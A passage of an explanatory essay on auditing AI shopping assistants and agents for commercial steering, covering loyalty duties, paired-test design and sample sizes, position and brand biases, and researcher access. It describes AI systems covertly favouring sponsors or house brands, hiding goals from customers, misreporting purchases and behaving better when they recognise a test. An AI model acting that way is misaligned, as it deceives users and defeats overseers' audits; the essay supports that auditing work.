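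The promise on disclosure is the easiest to check but probably the least valuable, since labels barely reduced the chatbot's influence in the bookshop. The promise on named purchases needs its exception for lower prices, because many people would be annoyed to learn that their assistant had found the same batteries for $3 less and hadn't told them.

Changing the owner's name works as a test for a shop listing, but it would not reveal a preference for a well-known cloud service that a model had picked up in training. For such services, the provider could promise that its model will choose the provider's own services at most five percentage points more often than unaffiliated models do. On the single requests that Catal and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash would have exceeded that limit and GPT-5.4 would have stayed within it.

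Promises about a company's aims are the hardest to make checkable. OpenAI says that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, but conversation length would not show whether this is true, because a long conversation can mean that the user is learning something or that the assistant keeps asking unnecessary questions. A company could instead promise something about its internal decisions, for instance that nobody who trains the model earns a bonus for longer conversations or higher advertising revenue. Only someone with access to internal records could verify this, in a role like that of the trustee who monitors Amazon's commitments in Europe.

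### Making a breach expensive

A promise costs little to break if nothing follows. In the earlier example, steering paid when the extra margin, Δm, exceeded q × V, the provider's expected loss from customers who leave. If the provider also promises to pay D in compensation for a steered order, and outside checks lead to payment in a share s of such orders, steering pays only when

Δm > q × V + s × D

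With a single spoken answer, steering earned the provider an extra $2.50 and lost it an expected $0.75, for a net gain of $1.75. If the provider ended up compensating one in 20 steered customers, steering would stop being profitable once compensation reached $35 an order, since 5% of $35 is $1.75. That is a lot for a pack of batteries, but a provider that expects to keep its promise could easily afford it. If the checks caught only one steered order in 200, the compensation would have to be $350.

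Few companies are likely to offer this voluntarily. A cheaper alternative is to publish the results of regular outside tests, good or bad, and to give notice before weakening a promise. The publicity would raise q, because customers who would not notice the steering themselves could read about it.

### A duty of loyalty

Some legal scholars want the law to impose an obligation, so that users don't have to rely on companies to volunteer one. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that online companies that gather sensitive information from people who depend on them should owe those people duties similar to a doctor's or lawyer's. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed a broader duty that would forbid companies to process data or design digital tools in ways that conflict with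 the best interests of the people who trust them.

They were writing mainly about privacy, but the reasoning fits agents well. Clients need a lawyer's loyalty because they reveal secrets, cannot easily judge the work and let the lawyer act in their name. Someone who gives an agent their card, their diary and a vague request for healthy snacks is in much the same position. Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, and Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab have taken up the idea in a joint project called Loyal Agents. They treat loyalty both as a legal duty and as something developers have to build into an agent and test.

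A general duty, unlike specific promises, covers conduct nobody thought to list. A provider could keep every promise in the table above and still let its agent reorder snacks for a family whose cupboard is full. An agent that owed the family loyalty and knew the cupboard was full would have to tell them.

The duty may be weaker in practice than it sounds. An American investment adviser must either eliminate a conflict of interest or disclose it fully enough for the client to consent, and a lawyer can sometimes represent a client despite a conflict if the client agrees in writing. If a provider could meet its duty with a notice that people click past while setting up a speaker, users would gain little.

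Critics also find the standard vague. A customer who asks for dinner ideas might be best served by a pizza, by the vegetables in the fridge or by whatever makes the evening easiest, and a judge can't easily tell which. Hartzog and Richards have answered this kind of criticism by proposing more specific rules under the general duty, such as rules on personalisation and on influencing people. Checkable promises could make the duty more specific for assistants in the same way. A provider that kept them would have good evidence of loyalty, and a court could reserve the general duty for clear abuses that the promises didn't cover.

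Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen raised a different objection in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Company directors owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders. If the company lives on advertising, a duty to users will conflict with that loyalty all the time, and Khan and Pozen doubted that directors would put a vague duty to users first. They worried that the duty would make such companies look trustworthy and distract lawmakers from changing how the companies earn money. A law could state that the duty to users comes first, but it would be a constant struggle to enforce against a company whose income depends on the conflict.

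If a duty of loyalty ended free services, people who cannot afford a subscription would lose the most. Altman defends adverts by saying that many people want to use a lot of AI and don't want to pay for it. Research cited by Communicate Online suggests that roughly four in five users would accept adverts for free access.

But accepting adverts is different from accepting biased advice. A newspaper reader may be happy to see a car advert and still object if the manufacturer paid for the review beside it. OpenAI's principles separate adverts from answers, so a duty that applied only to answers and purchases would still allow its adverts. It would restrict Amazon more, because Amazon sells places among Alexa's suggestions, and it would also restrict any provider that takes commission from sellers. Those providers might have to charge more or promote products separately from their advice.

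A duty of loyalty also suits some assistants better than others. Nobody expects the assistant on a shoe shop's website to recommend a rival shop, so the Model Spec's permission to promote the shop's own products seems reasonable. An agent that someone uses for all their shopping is more like a personal adviser. Alexa for Shopping is in between, because it is run by a retailer but remembers what a household says in its kitchen and can buy from other retailers. A law would have to specify which assistants owe loyalty. How a provider advertises its assistant would be a sensible guide, since a company that sells a "personal" assistant has invited people to rely on it.

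## How can an audit detect steering?

If a provider promises that payments will not change its assistant's choices, an auditor can check with a paired test, which changes who pays and keeps everything else the same. Auditors can also compare the assistant's choices with an independent ranking, collect records from real customers, or inspect the provider's systems.

| Method | Steps | Access needed | What it can miss |
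|---|---|---|---|
| Paired test | Make the same request twice, changing only the sponsor or the brand's owner, and compare the choices | A shop page or system prompt that the auditor can edit | Bias that does not depend on the sponsor, such as always choosing the dearest pack |
| Independent ranking | Rank the products by the user's needs without knowing who sells them, then see which good ones the assistant passes over | The assistant's answers and a full list of products | Needs that the ranking ignores |
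| Donated data | Ask customers to share their orders or conversations, then compare what similar people were offered | Customers' consent and a way to export the records | People who do not volunteer |
| Inspection | Read the system prompts and ranking rules, then check them against logs of what the assistant showed and sold | The provider's cooperation, or legal powers | Preferences that a model picked up in training and no rule mentions |

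A paired test gives the clearest evidence of cause, but outsiders cannot change Alexa's sponsors without a seller's help. For example, a battery company that advertises on Amazon could switch its campaign on and off at random while testers ask Alexa for batteries. If Alexa named the company's packs more often among its unlabelled suggestions when the campaign was on, the advertising would be influencing answers that look unpaid.

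Dash and colleagues compared Alexa's choices with the ranking on Amazon's own website, which may share Alexa's biases. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, used a more independent measure. They had 12 models choose from search results for products, hotels and academic papers. Another model judged which of the user's requirements each item met, without seeing which website the item came from. Song and colleagues then looked at pairs in which one item met one more requirement than the other. When the worse item came from a website the model generally favoured and the better one from a website it avoided, the model typically chose the worse item about two thirds of the time. When the better item came from the favoured website and the worse one from the avoided website, the model chose the worse item about 2% of the time.

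This method can reveal a bias without explaining it. All 12 models favoured Walmart, including three made by Alibaba, which runs rival online shops, so probably nobody paid for that preference. Counting how many requirements an option meets is also only a rough guide to quality, since a hotel can miss one and still be the nicer place to stay.

Donated records show what real customers experienced, but volunteers are unusual customers. Farronato and colleagues needed people who would install a browser extension. Only 52% of those who answered their first survey shopped mainly on a computer, and 76% of that group used the right browser, so these two requirements alone excluded about 60% of respondents. A browser extension also cannot record what happens on an Echo. Echo owners could instead donate the transcripts that Amazon keeps of their requests. Dash and colleagues downloaded these transcripts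 for their own test account.

Inspection can settle questions that the other methods leave open, such as whether anyone told the assistant to favour a sponsor. Without it, an auditor has to infer a hidden goal from the replies, a problem that *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) studies with 15 models. The auditor needs to see the logs as well as the rules. Liu (2026) points out in *TourMart* that a travel company may have an internal rule against mentioning high-commission offers first, and that such a rule can stop working unnoticed when the model changes. An auditor could use the logs to check whether the assistant followed the rule, but not sales figures, because bookings can rise whether the advice is good or merely persuasive.

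### A paired test with two packs of batteries

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a shopping agent favours its provider's house brand. The auditor builds a test page with two packs of AA batteries, A and B, under invented brand names. Both cost $9, have 4.5 stars from 2,000 reviews and arrive the next day. The test then runs as follows:

1. In the first version, the page states that the provider owns brand A and an outside company owns brand B.
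2. In the second version, the auditor swaps those two statements and changes nothing else.
3. In each version, A comes first on the page in half of the trials and B in the other half.
4. The auditor asks the agent to buy a pack of AA batteries, alternating between the versions and starting a new session each time.
5. The auditor compares how often the agent buys A in the two versions.

An agent that does not care about ownership should buy A equally often in both. Because its choices vary from one trial to the next, the auditor has to decide in advance how many trials to run:

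n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of trials in each version, and p₁ and p₂ are the two purchase rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To detect a rise from 50% to 60%, the auditor needs 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 trials in each version.

Suppose the auditor runs each version 400 times, and the agent buys A 240 times when A is the house brand and 200 times when B is. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The provider gains about half that difference, or five orders in every hundred, because the swap takes the house-brand label away from one pack and gives it to the other, and the difference includes both effects. Across the two versions, the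 agent buys the house brand 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if ownership did not matter.

Smaller tests are much less informative. With 100 trials, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of about ±10 points:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.098

Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials in each condition, which is enough to show that a model usually favours the sponsor but too few to rank two models that differ by a few percentage points. In the battery test, an audit with 100 trials of each version would detect a rise from 50% to 60% only about 30% of the time.

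Finding no difference is also weak evidence of neutrality unless the test is large. If the agent bought A half the time in 385 trials of each version, the true difference could still be about 7 points. A provider that promised to keep the difference within two points could therefore pass with a difference more than three times that limit. Detecting a two-point difference takes about 9,800 trials per version, which is practical for a model that software can query but laborious for a speaker that needs each request spoken aloud.

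The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Repeating one sentence 385 times mostly shows how the agent responds to that sentence, so the auditor should vary the wording and test many products. Requests for the same product tend to produce similar results, so the auditor will need more trials than the formula gives.

Liu's experiment shows that a test can be too small to establish steering even when all the evidence points the same way. In a simulated travel agency, one language model wrote sales messages with instructions to maximise commission. A second model played the traveller, reading either the sales message or a plain description of the same trip, and a fixed formula turned its impressions into a decision to accept or refuse. With one model as the traveller, the sales message raised acceptance by 7.7 percentage points across 143 pairs. With another, the two decisions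 differed in only five pairs. In all five, the traveller accepted the trip after reading the sales message and refused it after reading the plain description. If the sales message had no effect, all five differences would still point the same way 6.25% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵), above the usual 5% threshold. When Liu extended the test to 270 pairs, eight pairs differed, all in favour of the sales message, and the result became significant.

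The 7.7-point effect applies to simulated travellers who were close to undecided, so the effect on ordinary customers could be much smaller. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) cautions that simulated users are generally unreliable stand-ins for people. Liu's test also compared two descriptions of a trip that the agency's model had already chosen, so it could not detect whether the model had chosen that trip for its commission.

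### Position can imitate steering or cause it

The battery test varies which pack comes first because a product's position strongly affects what shopping agents choose. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels, and had three models shop there.

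All three models favoured the top row, but they differed on the columns. If all eight products were identical, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the one at the bottom right an estimated 4.5% of the time, and about five times as often if it were in the second or third column of the top row. GPT-4.1 strongly preferred the left-hand column, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaned towards the right. Position still affected the agents' choices when they were told to ignore it, and when they received a plain text list instead of a web page.

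Allouah and colleagues also expressed these effects in money. They estimated how much a seller could raise a product's price in return for a better position without losing sales:

price multiple = exp(−β_position / β_price)

The coefficient β_position measures how much the better position adds to a product's appeal, and β_price, which is negative, measures how much a higher price takes away. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product to the top row gives exp(1.224 / 1.623), or about 2.1, so the seller could charge more than twice as much without reducing its appeal. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same move would offset a price increase of only 17%. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) proposes auditing all kinds of marketing cues this way. The method would also suit house brands, since "the agent will pay $1.20 more for our own batteries" means more to most people than a difference of 10 percentage points.

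The order in which offers arrive can affect an agent's choice, as can their position in a list. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft, in which shopping agents search for businesses, exchange messages with them and pay. When three identical businesses appeared in the search results, the most capable models chose each about equally often. But when the businesses then sent offers, the agents accepted the first to arrive between 60% and 100% of the time, and the third usually had almost no chance of being accepted.

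An option's position strongly affected GPT-4.1's choices in the mock shop but hardly affected them in the simulated market's search results. In the market, the model could ask questions before deciding, while in the shop it had to choose from what was on the page. An auditor therefore cannot use another experiment's results to correct for position and has to vary the order of options in each new test.

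Varying the order also has a drawback. An agent that always accepts the first offer will buy A in half of the trials whoever owns it, so the battery test will find no preference for the house brand. But a provider that controls the order could steer all of that agent's purchases by delivering its own offer first. The auditor should therefore run a second test on the real shop, recording how often the provider's products come first and whether that changes when their ownership changes.

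### Other reasons a product may win

Models can rank famous brands higher even when no sponsor pays for it. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, asked four models to rank five product pages and changed the brand name on one. The same page ranked lower under an invented name than under its real one, and rewriting the text without changing the facts barely helped. If an auditor replaced "Duracell" with an unknown name and called it the house brand, they couldn't tell whether a change in rank came from ownership or fame.

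Inventing both names, as in the battery test, avoids this problem, but a provider's real system may favour Amazon Basics by name and not recognise a made-up brand. A good audit would therefore also use the real names, changing only the statement about who owns them, or compare the provider's assistant with models whose makers earn nothing from the brand.

An agent may also use ownership as a clue about a product. In another of Song and colleagues' experiments, agents chose between two products after the researchers swapped the names of the shops selling them. In the shopping tests, agents chose a product 19 to 65 percentage points more often when it carried the name of a favoured shop. Some explained that the shop usually had low prices, although the listing gave no price. Adding the same price to both listings weakened the preference in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 points. An auditor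 should therefore give the agent every fact a sensible shopper would want, so that it has less reason to guess from the owner's name.

Training can create such a preference without anybody intending it. Song and colleagues trained three small models to pick the better product in 5,000 choices between products from invented shops. In 80% of the choices, the better product came from the same shop. The trained models then chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time when both products were equally good. A provider could end up with a biased agent in the same way if it trained the agent on the purchases its own customers were happiest with. The effect on the user may be the same as that of deliberate steering, but finding the bias does not show that the provider intended it.

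An auditor also has to change the sponsor in the provider's instructions, not only on the product labels. In Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, a "Sponsored" label reduced a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to between 8% and 9%. An auditor who swapped only the labels might therefore conclude that an agent avoids sponsors' products, even if its provider had instructed it to promote them.

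Personalisation complicates audits because two customers can get different answers for good reasons. An auditor can repeat the test with several invented customers. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, 2026) uses profiles such as budget-conscious and wellness-focused shoppers, and Monaco and colleagues change a single sentence about the customer's attitude to price. But a short description is a poor substitute for ten years of purchases. To find out how an assistant treats an established customer, an auditor needs donated records or accounts with a real history, like the accounts researchers built up to study advertising on the Echo.

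Updates between runs can look like steering too. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final version, Allouah and colleagues found that the model went from slightly favoring the bottom row to clearly favoring the top one. One fitness watch's share of purchases fell by 25 percentage points, although nothing about the watch had changed. If an auditor had tested one sponsor before the update and another after it, the sponsor would have seemed responsible. Alternating between the two sponsors throughout the test prevents this, because an update then affects the results for both.

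Finally, the product that earns the provider more may also be the better one. The battery test avoids this problem by using identical packs, but on a real shop page the house brand may be cheaper or arrive sooner, and Farronato and colleagues found that many shoppers value Amazon's brands. An auditor of real purchases has to compare products that meet the customer's needs equally well, and should conclude that the assistant is steering only if it picks the house brand more often than the brand's merits justify.

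### Testing the assistant that customers use

Many researchers reach models through an API, an interface for software developers, because it lets them choose the model and repeat requests cheaply. Customers use an app or a website, where the provider adds instructions, search tools and perhaps adverts. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues tested whether the two give similar shopping advice. They took 117 questions that people had asked chatbots and sent each to the public website and then, a fraction of a second later, to the API.

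On average, ChatGPT's website and API shared only 12% of the source websites they displayed, and Gemini's shared about 15%. Some of this gap may be ordinary variation, since the chatbots' answers also changed when the researchers repeated a question. For 27% to 40% of questions, the chatbot called a product the best in one repeat but not in another, even on the same website. The overlap figures compare sources, so they do not measure how often the recommended products differed. Still, the low overlap is a good reason not to treat an API test that finds no steering as evidence about the product people use. The researchers also could not confirm which model they were testing on ChatGPT's website, because it did not tell logged-out users.

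### What agents add

Unlike an audit of a chatbot, an audit of a shopping agent has to check purchases as well as recommendations. An agent might recommend the cheaper product and then buy it from a seller that charges more for delivery, or accept a monthly subscription that the customer never requested. The auditor should record the product, seller, total price and any recurring order, and compare them with both the customer's request and the agent's account of what it did. The auditor can do this cheaply in a mock shop, but in a real shop someone has to pay for the goods or cancel the order in time.

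The customer also never learns about options that the agent ignored. In the simulated market, most models contacted only a few businesses, even when their search returned up to 100. A provider could steer the customer by leaving rivals out of the search results. If the agent then chose fairly among the rest, an auditor who looked only at the final choice would miss the steering.

Detecting steering requires a record of what the agent searched for and found, and some providers reveal more of it than others. Monaco and colleagues could see the order of GPT's searches, so they examined whether it put brand names into its first search, before it had seen any results. The APIs for Gemini and Perplexity did not return that order. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that OpenAI's API listed the pages its search had returned, while Google's listed only those used in the answer, so an outsider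 could not see whether Gemini had found a rival and discarded it.

Steering can start earlier, with the questions an agent asks. If it asks a customer whether long life matters but never mentions price, the customer may describe needs that fit the expensive pack. A paired test can check for this if the auditor swaps the sponsor before the conversation begins and compares the questions as well as the purchases.

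A system may also behave better when it recognises a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Four hundred requests for batteries from new accounts would be easy to spot, and a model might infer from an artificial-looking shop that no real customer is involved. Even if the provider does not intend to cheat, software that blocks fraud may treat automated visitors differently. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues tried to look like ordinary visitors by using fresh browser profiles and household internet connections in the Netherlands. Auditors can also check their results against donated records, which may show that an assistant treats test accounts fairly but steers comparable customers, in which case the test alone would have missed the steering.

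### Who is allowed to look?

Providers' terms of service commonly forbid automated requests and data collection. An auditor who breaks these terms may lose the accounts or be sued for breach of contract. Criminal liability is less likely in the United States than researchers once feared. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court held that academics who wanted to test job websites for discrimination using fake profiles would not violate the federal hacking law merely by breaking the websites' terms. But companies can still sue for breach of contract, and a small research group may give up an audit rather than risk a lawsuit.

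Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets some researchers ask a national regulator to approve access to non-public data from the largest platforms and search engines. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, which, according to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, include risks to consumers buying online. The company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. A separate provision covers data that is already public, and it is also open to researchers at non-profit organisations.

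The same law requires these companies to pay auditors each year, and those auditors can see far more than an outsider. But they have their own conflict of interest, because the company they examine may hire them again. For ChatGPT's search function, the duties start four months after OpenAI was notified of its August designation, so around the end of the year. Most assistants have no such designation. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* notes that chatbots from outside suppliers already run on more than 10,000 websites. Nobody studying a small shop's chatbot can rely on Article 40.

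EU data protection law covers many more companies and lets people request a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, which they can pass on to a researcher. This works for orders and conversations, but it will not reveal the system prompt or the products the assistant considered and rejected.

Providers have good reasons to limit access. People tell assistants about their health and debts, and a speaker can sometimes be recognised even after names are removed from a conversation. Publishing a system prompt can help attackers get around it. Automated audits also look much like a competitor copying a catalogue or a criminal trying stolen passwords.

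They also worry that sellers would exploit published ranking rules. Allouah and colleagues gave a model a product's features and its rivals' sales, and asked it to rewrite the description to appeal to shopping agents. A single rewrite produced a large gain in a quarter of the cases, including one of nearly 24 percentage points of market share. Monaco and colleagues found that rewriting barely changed a page's rank, so the danger may depend on the product and the model. But sellers who knew the exact rules would probably do better than those who were guessing.

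These concerns justify controlling who sees the data and what they publish, but they are weaker grounds for keeping every independent auditor out. Researchers can analyse conversations on the provider's own secure computers, and a trustee like the one that monitors Amazon's European commitments can read ranking rules without publishing them. For paired tests, a provider could give approved researchers written permission to use automated accounts, with limits on the number of requests. The researchers should not have to say which accounts are theirs until the test is over, because a provider that knows could make the assistant behave better for those accounts.
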